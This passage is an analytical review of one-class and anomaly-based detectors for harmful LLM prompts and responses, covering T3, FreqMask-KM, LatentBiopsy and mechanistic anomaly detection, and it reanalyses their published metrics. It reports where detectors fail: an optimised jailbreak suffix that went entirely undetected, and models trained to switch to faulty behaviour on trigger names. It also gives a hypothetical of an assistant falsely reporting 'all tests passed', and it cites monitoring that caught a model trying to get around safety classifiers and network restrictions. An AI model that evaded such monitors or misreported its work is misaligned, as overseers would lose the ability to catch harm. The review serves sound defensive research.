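Ganguly and colleagues' detector, T3, adapts Forte from images to text. It compares each prompt with its nearest neighbours instead of with an average, which suits the geometry of embeddings. If 1,024 independent coordinates each had a standard deviation of 1, nearly every point would lie 30 to 34 units from the average. Ganguly and colleagues found that 10,000 safe embeddings similarly formed a thin shell around a nearly empty centre. A text near the centre would be very atypical, but a detector that measures distance from the average would rate it the least anomalous.

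In the main experiments, the researchers took about 40,000 safe prompts from public collections such as Alpaca and Dolly. They embedded each prompt with three encoders (Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, BGE-M3 and E5-Large-v2) and scaled the embeddings to length 1. They then split the prompts randomly into two halves. They used one half as the reference set and the other to represent incoming traffic, which established how safe prompts normally compare with the reference set.

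T3 computes a ball around each prompt, just large enough to reach the prompt's k-th nearest neighbour in the same group, whether reference or tested. It then computes four measures for each tested prompt.

| Measure | Value for a tested prompt |
|---|---|
| Precision | 1 if it falls inside any reference prompt's ball, otherwise 0 |
| Density | The number of reference balls that contain it, divided by k times the number of reference prompts |
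| Recall | The share of reference prompts that fall inside its own ball |
| Coverage | 1 if its own ball contains any reference prompt, otherwise 0 |

The names come from research on image generators. They don't refer to the precision and recall of a detector.

T3 takes four measures from each of three encoders, which gives 12 numbers per prompt. It fits either a one-class support vector machine or a Gaussian mixture to these numbers for safe prompts, then scores a new prompt by how improbable its numbers are under that model. T3 needs little data, since its AUROC was already about 0.9 with 1,000 safe examples.

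### Results, and a problem with the main measure

Ganguly and colleagues report their results mainly as FPR@95, which they define in the usual way as the share of safe prompts flagged at the threshold that catches 95% of harmful ones. But the published numbers don't fit that definition. One test used 46 harmful and 250 safe prompts, and the reported FPR@95 was 4.35%. That is 2 of the 46 harmful prompts, while 10 of the 250 safe prompts would be 4.0% and 11 would be 4.4%. On OR-Bench, a set of safe prompts that models often refuse and toxic prompts that they should refuse, the Gaussian mixture's FPR@95 was 22.17%. That is 133 of the 600 toxic prompts, and no whole number of the 1,500 safe prompts gives the same percentage.

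The figures therefore appear to be the share of harmful prompts *missed* when the detector flags 5% of safe prompts. On this reading, the 2.0% for OffensEval, a collection of offensive tweets, means that T3 caught 98% of the tweets at a 5% false positive rate. That is still a strong result, but a system that flags 5% of harmless prompts raises 2.5 times as many false alarms as one that flags 2%. The table gives the published figures and the sensitivity they imply on this reading. Ranges cover the two versions of T3.

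| Harmful prompts from | T3's AUROC | T3's published FPR@95 | Implied sensitivity at 5% FPR | Lowest published FPR@95 of another detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | 0.99 | 2.0–2.5% | 97–98% | 51.7% (Perspective) |
| AdvBench | 0.96–0.97 | 15.8–17.3% | 83–84% | 66.5% (PolyGuard) |
| OR-Bench | 0.91–0.93 | 22.2–25.2% | 75–78% | 14.8% (Llama Guard 3) |
| HarmBench | 0.76–0.81 | 58.5–67.0% | 33–42% | 36.0% (Llama Guard 3) |
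| XSTest | 0.58–0.68 | 81.4–87.6% | 12–19% | 73.8% (Perspective) |

Perspective is a service that scores comments for toxicity, and PolyGuard, like Llama Guard, is a supervised classifier. T3 was far ahead on offensive tweets and AdvBench but behind on the other three datasets, and on XSTest one version did only slightly better than guessing. XSTest's unsafe questions are written to resemble safe ones, so they are short, plain and grammatical. The safe prompts came from the general collections, not from XSTest, so T3 did poorly even though it didn't have to distinguish the unsafe questions from the safe ones they were written to resemble.

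The comparison with other detectors is less favourable to T3 than Ganguly and colleagues suggest. Their claimed 37-fold improvement over the best alternative on OffensEval is measured against DuoGuard, a supervised classifier with an FPR@95 of 75.2%, although Perspective's was lower, at 51.7%. On another collection of hate speech, from Davidson and others, T3's best figure was 3.5% and Perspective's was 10.7%. Perspective did better on CivilComments, a collection of online comments, with 14.1% against T3's 17.2%. The tests also put PolyGuard at a disadvantage, because it judges a prompt together with a response and the researchers gave it the same stock refusal as the response every time.

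T3's lead over older one-class methods is much larger. Most of those methods had an FPR@95 above 80% on toxic text, and often above 95% on the attack prompts. Plain Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.73 on the six toxicity collections, although it had looked very good in the demonstration with 2,000 toxic texts.

T3's accuracy may also depend on the choice of encoder. When Ganguly and colleagues repeated the toxicity tests with an encoder of 4 billion parameters, the support vector version's FPR@95 on OffensEval rose from 2.0% to 41.1%. With 8 billion parameters, it was 39.8%. They describe T3 as robust to the choice of encoder and present these tests as evidence that it still beats the older methods, which it does, but they do not explain the higher false positive rates.

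### Why a prompt's score depends on its company

Two of T3's measures, precision and density, depend only on the prompt and the reference set. Recall and coverage also depend on the other prompts in the batch, because those prompts determine the size of the ball around the tested prompt. In a batch full of malware requests, each request has close neighbours, so its ball is small and contains no safe reference prompts. If the same request arrives among harmless ones, its nearest neighbours are further away, so its ball is larger and takes in some of the reference prompts, which makes the request look normal.

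The theory in *Trust The Typical* makes it possible to estimate the size of this effect. For large samples, and for harmful prompts in regions where safe prompts also occur, the chance that a prompt's coverage is 1 is

1 − e^(−λkr),

where λ is the number of reference prompts per tested prompt and r is how common such prompts are in the reference set relative to the tested batch. Suppose λ is 1, k is 5, and a certain kind of prompt is 100 times as common among harmful prompts as among safe ones. If half the batch is harmful, a prompt of this kind has coverage 9% of the time, against almost 100% for an ordinary safe prompt. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, the figures are 98.9% and 99.3%. Coverage has then become almost useless as a signal, though neither the prompt nor the reference set has changed.

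In the Forte paper, Ganguly and colleagues acknowledge that recall and coverage make the method a comparison between two samples. They argue that this is usually not a problem in production, where incoming data is a mixture of normal and abnormal items. But the proportion of abnormal items matters, and the OR-Bench test set was 29% harmful, far more than a developer would expect in ordinary traffic. T3 might do well against a coordinated attack with thousands of similar prompts, which would come closer to the test conditions, but one person asking one dangerous question is a harder case.

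Batch size also matters because average recall for safe prompts is k/n, where n is the number of prompts tested together. In a speed test, the researchers fitted T3 to 1,000 safe examples and scored texts 32 at a time. If T3 searched for neighbours only among those 32, average recall would be about 16 times what it was in the 500-prompt half used for fitting, and the fitted model could misclassify safe prompts as anomalous. The test measured only running time, so it doesn't show whether this error occurs. T3 slowed text generation by 1.5% to 6%.

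A developer could avoid this dependence on the batch by dropping recall and coverage. When Ganguly and colleagues did so on four collections, AUROC fell from at least 0.997 to 0.949–0.967, and FPR@95 rose from 0.1–1.6% to 21–35%. Replacing the live batch with a fixed set of safe prompts would also remove the dependence, but a harmful prompt would then have only safe neighbours, as it does in traffic where harm is rare. The results without recall and coverage are therefore probably a better guide to live performance than the headline figures.

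### Unusual and harmful are different properties

A detector that measured unusualness perfectly would still flag some harmless text because it is unusual and miss some harmful text because it is ordinary. Both kinds of text occur in conversations with a chatbot.

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | A bread recipe for someone who asked for one | Code with a security hole, in reply to a routine programming question |
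| Unusual | A polite conversation machine-translated into Swahili | A recipe for acid disguised as a riddle |

A one-class detector should handle the bread recipe and the riddle correctly, but it will tend to flag the Swahili conversation and miss the insecure code. Feng and colleagues' results on whole conversations follow this pattern. Adding Mahalanobis distance to their classifier caused many false alarms on Swahili. It also raised sensitivity to jailbreaks from 46.3% to 64.7%, but sensitivity to insecure code reached only 1.8%.

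Feng and colleagues reply that developers can add harmless oddities to the safe examples, as they did with 20 Swahili conversations. This is reasonable, but developers can only do it after noticing the problem, one kind of text at a time. One-class detectors were meant to remove the need to list known harms, and this fix partly brings that work back by requiring a list of known harmless oddities. More safe examples will not help detect harmful text that looks ordinary, because they reinforce the detector's treatment of such text as normal.

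Ganguly and colleagues argue that unsafe prompts are unusual more often than one would think, because an adversarial prompt must depart from natural language to exploit a weakness in the model. That is plausible for many jailbreaks, but a direct request needs no tricks if the model is willing to answer it. In the paper's tests, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.27 on AdvBench and 0.22 on MaliciousInstruct, another list of harmful requests. Both figures are far below the 0.5 expected from guessing, which means the harmful requests tended to look more normal than the safe ones by this measure. This is probably because the harmful requests are short, general instructions, while safe prompts cover every topic and format users bring to a chatbot. T3's neighbour measures did much better on the same two lists, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.97 and 0.76 to 0.83, so whether a prompt counts as unusual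 depends heavily on the measure.

Some of T3's tests also blur the distinction. On WildGuardMix, a collection of labelled prompts, a prompt counted as harmful if it was labelled either "harmful" or "adversarial". T3 therefore got credit for flagging harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. Its AUROC of 0.86 to 0.89 on the human-labelled portion partly measures how well it detects strange phrasing rather than harm.

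### Does T3 detect harm or the source of a text?

Most of T3's safe prompts came from collections of instructions and questions, and most of its harmful ones from other datasets, so T3 could be using the kind of shortcut that Fomin found in probes. OffensEval, for example, consists of tweets, which differ from chatbot instructions in length, spelling and tone, whether or not they are offensive. A detector that flagged every tweet would do at least as well on this test as T3 did. Running T3 on inoffensive tweets would show how much of its success came from recognising tweets, but the published results don't include this comparison.

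T3's results on specialised topics have the same weakness. Fitted only to general English prompts, it had an AUROC above 0.99 on harmful prompts about programming and about human resources. Ganguly and colleagues conclude that harmful content leaves a consistent geometric mark across domains. But the safe prompts again came from the general collections, so T3 never had to distinguish a harmful question about human resources from an ordinary one. In another of their experiments, the safe set was mathematics problems and the "anomalies" were texts about philosophy, literature and cooking. Nearly every method separated them, often almost perfectly. Texts about cooking aren't dangerous, so a change of topic alone can produce a high AUROC.

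The results across languages are stronger evidence that T3 detects toxicity. On RTP-LX, which contains toxic prompts in 14 languages, the support vector version's AUROC stayed between 0.977 and 0.982. If T3 were merely reacting to foreign languages, it should have done worse on the English prompts, but its AUROC there was 0.980. T3 must therefore be detecting something present in all 14 languages. This could be toxicity, as Ganguly and colleagues believe, or a difference in form between RTP-LX and the safe prompts, which came from the OpenAssistant collection, if that difference survives translation. Testing T3 on harmless prompts in the style of RTP-LX would separate the two explanations.

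Ganguly and colleagues also tested T3 on HILL, an attack that rewrites harmful requests as innocent-looking questions from a student. T3 had an AUROC of 0.98, and if the FPR@95 counts misses, it caught 44 of the 46 prompts. They take this as evidence that T3 can detect disguised harmful requests. With so few prompts, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. All the safe prompts also came from Dolly, where "I am studying chemistry" may be a rare way to begin a prompt. If so, T3 would flag prompts from real students too.

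The OR-Bench results are the best evidence that T3 detects more than a text's source. The researchers fitted T3 to 3,500 of the benchmark's safe prompts and tested it on other safe prompts and on toxic ones from the same benchmark, so a difference between unrelated collections can't explain the AUROC of 0.91 to 0.93. The safe and toxic subsets may still differ in style, but this is a much fairer test than comparing tweets with instructions. The results don't show that T3 would avoid over-refusal in ordinary use, because it was fitted to thousands of the borderline prompts that usually cause over-refusal. A version fitted to general prompts might flag many of the borderline ones.

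In the other same-source test, Ganguly and colleagues scored model responses instead of prompts, and no method did significantly better than chance. They used hh-rlhf, an Anthropic dataset in which people compared pairs of replies, and treated the chosen replies as safe and the rejected ones as harmful. The embeddings of the two replies in a pair were nearly identical, with a cosine similarity above 0.95. Ganguly and colleagues blame the data, since some of the "safe" replies contain long lists of profanities, and conclude that T3 works only if someone curates the safe examples carefully. However, their own appendix lists hh-rlhf among the sources of T3's safe prompts in the main experiments. Their criticism of the data is reasonable, because a rejected reply is only one that somebody liked less than the alternative, and it may be harmless. The failure is therefore little evidence of how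 T3 would handle a reply that contained working malware, and T3's successes on prompts don't show that either.

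## Does reading the model's activations make anomalies easier to find?

T3 uses embeddings from separate encoders, which reflect only a text's content. A model's own activations may also reflect what the model was computing when it generated the text, so they could make anomalies easier to detect. One-class detectors that use activations rank harmful responses above most harmless ones. But at a strict threshold they miss far more harmful responses than a supervised probe does. They also score some kinds of unfamiliar harmless text higher than harmful text.

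### Distances in thousands of dimensions

At each layer, LLaMA3-8B represents every *token* (a word or part of a word) with 4,096 numbers. A detector that measures distance from the average for safe examples adds up a contribution from every number, though most of the numbers probably have little to do with harm.

Suppose safe texts vary independently in all 4,096 coordinates, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. Their squared distance from the average is then about 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 90. Suppose also that harmful texts differ from safe ones in only one coordinate, where they lie 4 standard deviations from the safe average. This adds only about 16 to the squared distance, much less than the standard deviation of 90. A detector that used only that coordinate would have an AUROC of 0.995, but one that used all 4,096 would have an AUROC of 0.55. Mahalanobis distance,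 which corrects for correlations, would do no better because these coordinates are uncorrelated.

Real activations are easier to work with because their coordinates are correlated and safe texts vary mainly in a limited number of directions. But without any examples of harm, it is hard to find the directions that matter.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

Picking a few of the 4,096 coordinates wouldn't work, because a coordinate rarely stands for anything by itself. Models seem to represent more concepts than they have coordinates. Each concept is a direction that involves many coordinates, and the directions overlap slightly.

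A sparse autoencoder, the tool Fomin used to look for shortcuts in probes, tries to separate the concepts again. Its encoder turns the activations a into a longer list of features,

z = ReLU(Wa + b),

where W and b are learned numbers and ReLU replaces every negative value with zero. A decoder D then tries to rebuild the activations from the features. Training minimises

‖a − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The term ‖a − D(z)‖² penalises poor reconstruction, and λ‖z‖₁ penalises the sum of the features, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. Chen and colleagues trained an autoencoder for each model, using only activations from safe text. The autoencoder for LLaMA3-8B turned 4,096 numbers into 16,384 features, of which about 66 were active at a time. The training does not guarantee that each feature stands for a single concept.

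A longer list can help because similar texts tend to activate the same features, so within a group of similar texts most features are always zero and add no noise to distance measurements. Chen and colleagues call this *local sparsity*. They measured it by counting the directions needed to account for 90% of the variation among safe examples. For LLaMA3-8B, the count was 72 across all examples and features. Within groups of similar examples, using only the features each group activated most often, the median was 22.

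### FreqMask-KM, step by step

The simpler of Chen and colleagues' two detectors, FreqMask-KM, works as follows.

1. **Encode.** The model writes its response. The detector takes the activations at the last token of that response, from one layer, and the autoencoder converts them into features.
2. **Cluster.** An algorithm called K-means sorts the safe examples into 50 to 200 clusters, placing each example with the cluster whose average, or centre, is nearest.
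3. **Mask.** The detector counts how often each feature is active across all the safe examples and keeps only the most frequent ones, between 25 and 400 depending on the model.
4. **Score.** For a new response with features z, the detector finds the nearest centre μ and adds up the differences over the features it kept: s(x) = Σ|zⱼ − μⱼ|.

In an invented example, the mask keeps three features, the nearest centre is (5, 1, 0), and the new response has the values (9, 4, 0). The score is 4 + 3 + 0 = 7. The response activates the same features as its safe neighbours, only more strongly. Real harmful responses mostly behave this way. In a typical cluster, the kept features that most safe examples activate were almost the same as those that most harmful ones activate, with a median Jaccard index of at least 0.94 on every model.

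FreqMask-KM scores the model's output, unlike T3 and most of the probes in earlier sections. By the last token, the model has processed both the request and the output, so its activations can carry information about both. However, an alarm comes only after the model has finished writing.

The mask is meant to remove weak noise. Chen and colleagues construct a case in which one feature separates safe from harmful texts perfectly, while many others fire weakly at random. As the number of noisy features grows, the AUROC of the unmasked distance falls towards 0.5, even though each noisy feature gets weaker. With 16,384 noisy features, their formula gives an AUROC of about 0.65 without the mask and 1 with it. In the real tests, the mask raised AUROC by 0.119 on GPT-oss-20B and 0.090 on Gemma-4-26B, but by 0.010 or less on the other three large models.

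Because the mask keeps the features that safe text activates most often, it also discards any feature that safe text never activates, even though one might expect such a feature to be the clearest sign of something new.

Chen and colleagues also give a bound on how much safe data the method needs. Let d be the number of features and γ the gap between how often the last feature kept and the first feature dropped are active. The mask contains the right features with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of safe examples is at least

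(8/γ²) log(4d/δ).

For 16,384 features, a gap of 0.05 and a probability of 95%, the bound is about 45,000 examples. Doubling the number of features raises it by only 5%, but narrowing the gap to 0.01 raises it to about 1.1 million. The smaller gap seems more realistic when hundreds of features are candidates for a place. The theorem also covers only how well the detector learns the shape of the safe data. Chen and colleagues point out that whether this shape separates safe from harmful text also depends on the type of harm.

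### Good rankings and many missed detections

The main experiment used six models with 1.5 billion to 26 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers collected about 206,000 safe examples, fitted the detectors to 80% of them and kept the rest for testing. The safe examples included mathematics, programming, general-knowledge questions and everyday instructions, along with the harmless parts of the benchmarks that supplied the harmful examples. The harmful examples, about 314,000 per model, were requests for harmful content from BeaverTails, hateful language from ToxiGen, and HarmBench requests combined with eight attack methods.

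The detector scores responses, but some of the labels seem to describe the requests. For HarmBench, the researchers counted a correct refusal as safe. They don't describe doing the same for BeaverTails, so some of its "harmful" examples may be refusals.

The results in the table are averages over the five models with at least 8 billion parameters. LearnedMask-LoRA, Chen and colleagues' more complex detector, learns which features are needed to reconstruct each cluster's activations, then scores a response by its reconstruction error.

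| Detector | What it reads | AUROC | Sensitivity at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-class support vector machine | Activations | 0.858 | 44% |
| Mahalanobis distance | Activations | 0.893 | 48% |
| Gaussian mixture | Activations | 0.903 | 61% |
| FreqMask-KM | Autoencoder features | 0.904 | 47% |
| LearnedMask-LoRA | Autoencoder features | 0.909 | 62% |
| Supervised probe | Autoencoder features | 0.986 | 94% |

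On individual models, FreqMask-KM's AUROC ranged from 0.856 to 0.937. On the smallest model, Qwen2-1.5B, no one-class detector reached 0.8.

The autoencoder raised the AUROC of one simple method, which measures distance to cluster centres, from 0.692 to 0.806. But even without an autoencoder, Mahalanobis distance and the Gaussian mixture did about as well as the new detectors. Chen and colleagues argue that any successful method must exploit local sparsity, whether by design or implicitly. That claim is hard to refute if it also covers Mahalanobis distance, which describes all the safe text with a single average and covariance matrix. The theory also doesn't easily explain why FreqMask-KM's AUROC fell from 0.904 to 0.790 when they chose the features separately for each cluster, as local sparsity would suggest.

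The gap between the one-class detectors and the supervised probe looks modest in AUROC but very large in sensitivity at low false positive rates. On Qwen3-8B, FreqMask-KM had an AUROC of 0.915 and the probe 0.993, but at a 5% false positive rate FreqMask-KM caught 43% of harmful examples and the probe caught 96%. AUROC understates the gap because it averages sensitivity over every false positive rate from 0% to 100%. Rates below 5% make up only a twentieth of that range, so a detector that caught nothing there would lose at most 0.05. Most of the average comes from thresholds that few developers would use, because the detector would flag a large share of harmless text. The difference is clearer in how far each AUROC falls short of 1, which is the chance of ranking a random harmful example below a random safe one. This was 8.5% for FreqMask-KM and 0.7% for the probe, a twelvefold difference.

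Even these figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers chose each detector's settings by AUROC, which can't be computed without harmful examples. The scores depend heavily on those settings. On Ministral-8B, FreqMask-KM had an AUROC of 0.914 with 50 clusters, but 0.767 with 25 and 0.768 with 100. On Qwen3-8B, it scored 0.915 when it kept 200 features and 0.378 when it kept 50. A developer with no harmful examples would have no obvious way to tell the good settings from the bad ones. The researchers say they didn't tune the layer, but the results depend on that too. On HarmBench, the AUROC for LLaMA3-8B was 0.956 at layer 25 and 0.799 at layer 24, with the other settings unchanged.

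FreqMask-KM did much worse in a smaller test. Chen and colleagues took 50 harmful requests from AdvBench and used a jailbreak that adds an optimised string of text to each one. The jailbreak worked on 49 requests with LLaMA3-8B and 47 with Qwen2-1.5B, and FreqMask-KM flagged none of them. They treat this as an adaptive attack, meaning one designed to get past a known defence, and say they claim to detect only attacks that are not adaptive. However, the attack never used the detector's score and was optimised only to stop the model refusing. It was therefore an unfamiliar jailbreak of the kind a one-class detector should catch.

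### When harmless text is unfamiliar

In the main experiment, the safe test examples came from the same sources as the examples used to fit the detector. Chen and colleagues then added two kinds of harmless text that the detector had not seen: HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most likely ending to a short everyday scene, and a large set of ordinary requests for help from an Anthropic dataset. The table shows FreqMask-KM's AUROC with the new text included, and the share of the new text flagged at a threshold that flags 5% of familiar safe text.

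| Model | AUROC | New harmless text flagged | AUROC after correction | New harmless text flagged after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.265 | 92.0% | 0.986 | 0.2% |
| Ministral-8B | 0.522 | 73.0% | 0.973 | 1.2% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 0.712 | 15.5% | 0.978 | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.386 | 83.2% | 0.985 | 0.3% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 0.750 | 12.3% | 0.969 | 4.1% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.454 | 62.2% | 0.962 | 2.6% |

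On three of the six models, the uncorrected AUROC was below 0.5, so harmless text tended to look more suspicious than harmful text. This is more worrying than the false alarms on Swahili in Feng and colleagues' study, because a developer might reasonably forget to include machine-translated Swahili among the safe examples, but a chatbot mostly receives requests for help.

(The sensitivity figures for this test are hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues report that the uncorrected detector caught between 0% and 30% of harmful examples at a threshold based only on familiar safe text. Adding harmless text can't change how many harmful examples score above such a threshold, and the same detector caught 26% to 68% in the main experiment. They probably based the threshold on all the harmless text instead.)

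### Is the corrected detector still a one-class detector?

The correction in the table's last two columns uses labelled examples: 1% of the harmful text, 1% of the new harmless text, and a large sample of familiar safe text. It leaves the autoencoder, clusters and mask alone and replaces the score s(x) with

g(x) = a꜀ s(x) + b꜀,

where each cluster c has its own numbers a꜀ and b꜀. The researchers fit these numbers so that g(x) predicts whether an example is harmful. A cluster with few labelled examples stays close to values fitted on all the clusters together.

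This works so well because different kinds of text fall into different clusters. On every model, between two and nine clusters held half of the harmful examples, and between one and three other clusters held half of the new harmless text. On LLaMA3-8B, one cluster contained 60,372 harmful examples and 510 safe ones. The correction can raise every score in a cluster like that and lower every score in the clusters where requests for help fall. It can even make a꜀ negative, in which case the detector treats the responses closest to the safe centre, rather than the unusual ones, as the most suspicious in that cluster.

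Chen and colleagues argue that a developer could realistically label a small sample. The detector is arguably still mostly one-class, because it learns its features and clusters from safe text and the correction adds only two numbers per cluster, or 100 to 400 in total. It also needs very few labels to be useful. With about ten examples each of harmful and new harmless text, AUROC was already between 0.730 and 0.892.

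But 1% of the harmful text is about 3,100 examples, at least six times as many as Wang and colleagues used to train each of their supervised probes. The corrected detector is better described as a small supervised classifier built on one-class features. Its labelled examples also came from the same collections as the test examples, so the high AUROCs don't show how it would handle a new kind of harm or a third kind of unfamiliar harmless text. A useful comparison would be to train a probe from scratch on the same sample and test it on a kind of harm missing from that sample.

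Chen and colleagues advise against replacing supervised detectors with one-class ones. They warn that an operator who gets too many false alarms may loosen the threshold, and so miss more real harm.

### One angle instead of thousands of features

A much simpler way to avoid the problem of many dimensions is to reduce the activations to a single number. Llorente-Saguer (2026) does this in *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* with a detector called LatentBiopsy. It scores users' prompts, not outputs, and needs only 200 safe prompts, taken from the Alpaca collection of everyday instructions.

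LatentBiopsy takes the activations at the last token of each safe prompt and finds the direction c, of length 1, along which they vary most. For a new prompt with activations f, it computes the angle between f and c,

θ = arccos(f · c / ‖f‖).

An angle doesn't depend on the size of the activations, which grows from layer to layer for reasons unrelated to meaning. LatentBiopsy then fits a bell curve to the angles of the safe prompts and scores the new prompt by how improbable its angle θ is under that curve. This ranks prompts by |θ − μ|/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the safe angles.

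In the chat version of Qwen3.5-0.8B, the safe angles averaged 1.18 radians with a standard deviation of 0.27. Harmful prompts averaged 1.80, about 2.3 standard deviations above the safe mean. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, harmful prompts fell well below the safe mean. The score counts deviations in either direction equally, so it works for both models without anyone knowing in advance which side harmful prompts will be on.

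The tests covered three versions of each model: the original, one trained to follow instructions, and one from which the direction in the activations that produces refusals had been removed. With 520 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 520 further prompts from Alpaca, AUROC was between 0.937 and 0.964. Removing the refusal direction changed AUROC by at most 0.005, which agrees with Orgad and colleagues' finding that recognising harm and refusing it are largely separate in a model. Against 250 harmless XSTest prompts with alarming wording, AUROC was 1.000 for all six versions.

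The results are less impressive at a fixed threshold. The published precision figures imply that catching 90% of the harmful prompts meant also flagging 7% to 13% of the ordinary ones.

LatentBiopsy may have reached a perfect AUROC by detecting the style of AdvBench prompts rather than their harmfulness. The harmful prompts' angles had a standard deviation of only 0.03 to 0.05 radians, which Llorente-Saguer thinks is most likely because AdvBench prompts share a narrow template. LatentBiopsy also separated AdvBench from XSTest perfectly at every layer of the Qwen3.5 models, even the earliest, where activations still mostly reflect wording. Ganguly and colleagues' results also suggest that AdvBench is an odd test for anomaly detectors, since Mahalanobis distance on embeddings rated its prompts as more normal than safe ones.

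Llorente-Saguer lists other limits. Both models are small and from the Qwen family, he used the harmful test prompts to choose the layer, and there is no rule for setting a threshold. The choice of layer is probably a minor issue, because AUROC varied by less than 0.08 across layers. The lack of any test on prompts designed to evade LatentBiopsy matters more.

### Looking for unusual reasons

These detectors look for activations that are unusual in any way. *Mechanistic anomaly detection* aims more narrowly to flag outputs that a model produces for unusual internal reasons. Paul Christiano, founder of the non-profit Alignment Research Center, set out the idea in 2022. Suppose a coding assistant writes "all tests passed". It may have written this because it ran the tests and they passed, or because it learned that people approve of that sentence. A detector that reads only the output can't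 tell these cases apart, because the words are the same.

Working out everything a large model computes is still intractable, as *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) explains, though it could in principle reveal the difference. Mechanistic anomaly detection only has to flag that an unusual mechanism is active, so that people can investigate that case. Researchers often test detectors on models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears, hoping that a detector that works on these models will also work on misbehaviour that arises by itself.

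Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) ran one of the broadest tests in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a name from another group, such as Bob. The faulty rule sometimes gives the right answer. The researchers fitted anomaly detectors to activations from easy questions with four names from Alice's group. They then tested whether the detectors could pick out the cases from Bob's group among hard questions with names not used in the fitting.

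In an earlier version of the task, every normal prompt said "Alice" and every anomalous one said "Bob", so a detector could succeed just by recognising "Alice". The researchers removed this shortcut by adding more names, and detection on Mistral then got worse or stayed the same on every task but one.

The table gives the average AUROC over all the detectors they tried.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
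|---|---|---|
| Five kinds of arithmetic | 0.86–0.96 | 0.89–0.97 |
| Populations of cities | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.804 | 0.524 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.736 | 0.529 |
| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.415 |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 0.488 | 0.528 |

No detector worked across both models and all tasks. Some of Llama's scores were low because the model had not learned to behave differently for the two groups of names on hemispheres, science questions and sentence inference, so the detectors had no difference in behavior to find. Llama had learned to behave differently on populations and sentiment, but the best AUROCs there were only 0.581 and 0.741.

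Features from a sparse autoencoder didn't help. On Llama, Mahalanobis distance on plain activations had an average AUROC of 0.741. Counting the autoencoder features that the trusted examples had never activated, the kind of evidence FreqMask-KM discards, gave 0.737. The two methods also succeeded and failed in the same places, with a correlation of 0.99. Johnston and colleagues used autoencoders trained on the original models rather than the retrained ones, which may have put the autoencoder features at a disadvantage.

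They also tried to better capture why the model gave its answer by estimating how much the choice between "yes" and "no" would change if they altered each part of the network. Detectors based on these estimates were usually worse than those based on activations, but they sometimes did better than chance where the activation-based detectors failed. Simply combining the two kinds of information didn't improve the results.

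One result does support reading the activations. The detectors did about as well when the faulty rule happened to give the correct answer as when it gave a wrong one. On Mistral, for example, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.828 when the answer was correct and 0.790 when it was wrong. A correct answer alone could not have revealed which method the model was using. But the prompts contained different groups of names, which the model had learned to tell apart, so the detectors may have picked up the type of name rather than the faulty reasoning.

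Johnston and colleagues conclude that such detectors may be useful where mistakes do little harm, but that high-stakes uses need better detectors and better tests. The anomalies in their study were wrong answers to simple questions, not dangerous content. Detection was worse on Llama, the more capable of the two models, but two models are too few to show whether detection generally gets harder as models improve.

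## Why are most alarms false when harm is rare?

Researchers measure sensitivity on a set of harmful texts and the false positive rate on a set of harmless ones, and they choose the size of each set. A deployed detector receives whatever people send, and nearly all of it is harmless, so even a low false positive rate can produce far more false alarms than there are harmful exchanges.

### A million exchanges

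Suppose a chatbot handles a million exchanges and 100 of them are harmful, a base rate of 0.01%. A detector with a sensitivity of 95% flags 95 of the 100. If its false positive rate is 1%, it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless exchanges. Only 95 of its 10,094 alarms are correct, so its precision is 0.9%.

For the general case, let b be the base rate, s the sensitivity and f the false positive rate. Out of N exchanges, Nb are harmful and the detector flags Nbs of them. The other N(1 − b) are harmless and the detector flags N(1 − b)f of them. Dividing the correct alarms by all the alarms gives the precision, and N cancels:

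precision = bs / (bs + (1 − b)f).

The table applies this to the same million exchanges, with sensitivity fixed at 95%.

| False positive rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.05% | 95 | 500 | 16% |
| 0.0095% | 95 | 95 | 50% |

Half the alarms are correct only when bs = (1 − b)f, which requires a false positive rate of about 0.0095% here, or one harmless exchange in 10,500. When harm is rare, 1 − b is almost 1, so the false positive rate has to be about bs, slightly lower than the base rate. Raising sensitivity would hardly improve precision. A detector that caught all 100 harmful exchanges at a 1% false positive rate would still have a precision of only 1%.

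An alarm still raises the chance that an exchange is harmful from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 106. But most flagged exchanges are harmless because harmful exchanges are so rare.

This is hard to see on test sets because they contain so much harmful text. On OR-Bench, where 29% of the prompts were toxic, about 86% of the alarms from one version of T3 were correct at a 5% false positive rate, if its published figures count misses. If only 0.01% of the prompts were toxic and the error rates stayed the same, about one alarm in 640 would be correct.

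The base rate of 0.01% is invented, but one published figure is of similar size. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that internal monitoring detected the model trying to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions and, more rarely, trying to access a service illegitimately. It detected these attempts in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. The figure is only a rough guide, because it covers only the cases that the monitoring detected and concerns the model's own conduct rather than dangerous answers to users.

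The base rate also depends on whether the detector scores requests or outputs. Suppose 1,000 of the million requests are harmful and the model refuses 900 of them. At a 1% false positive rate, a detector of harmful requests would have a precision of 8.7%, while a detector of harmful outputs would have a precision of 0.9%. As a model refuses more of the harmful requests, a larger share of the alarms from any detector that checks its outputs will be false.

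### Axelsson's argument

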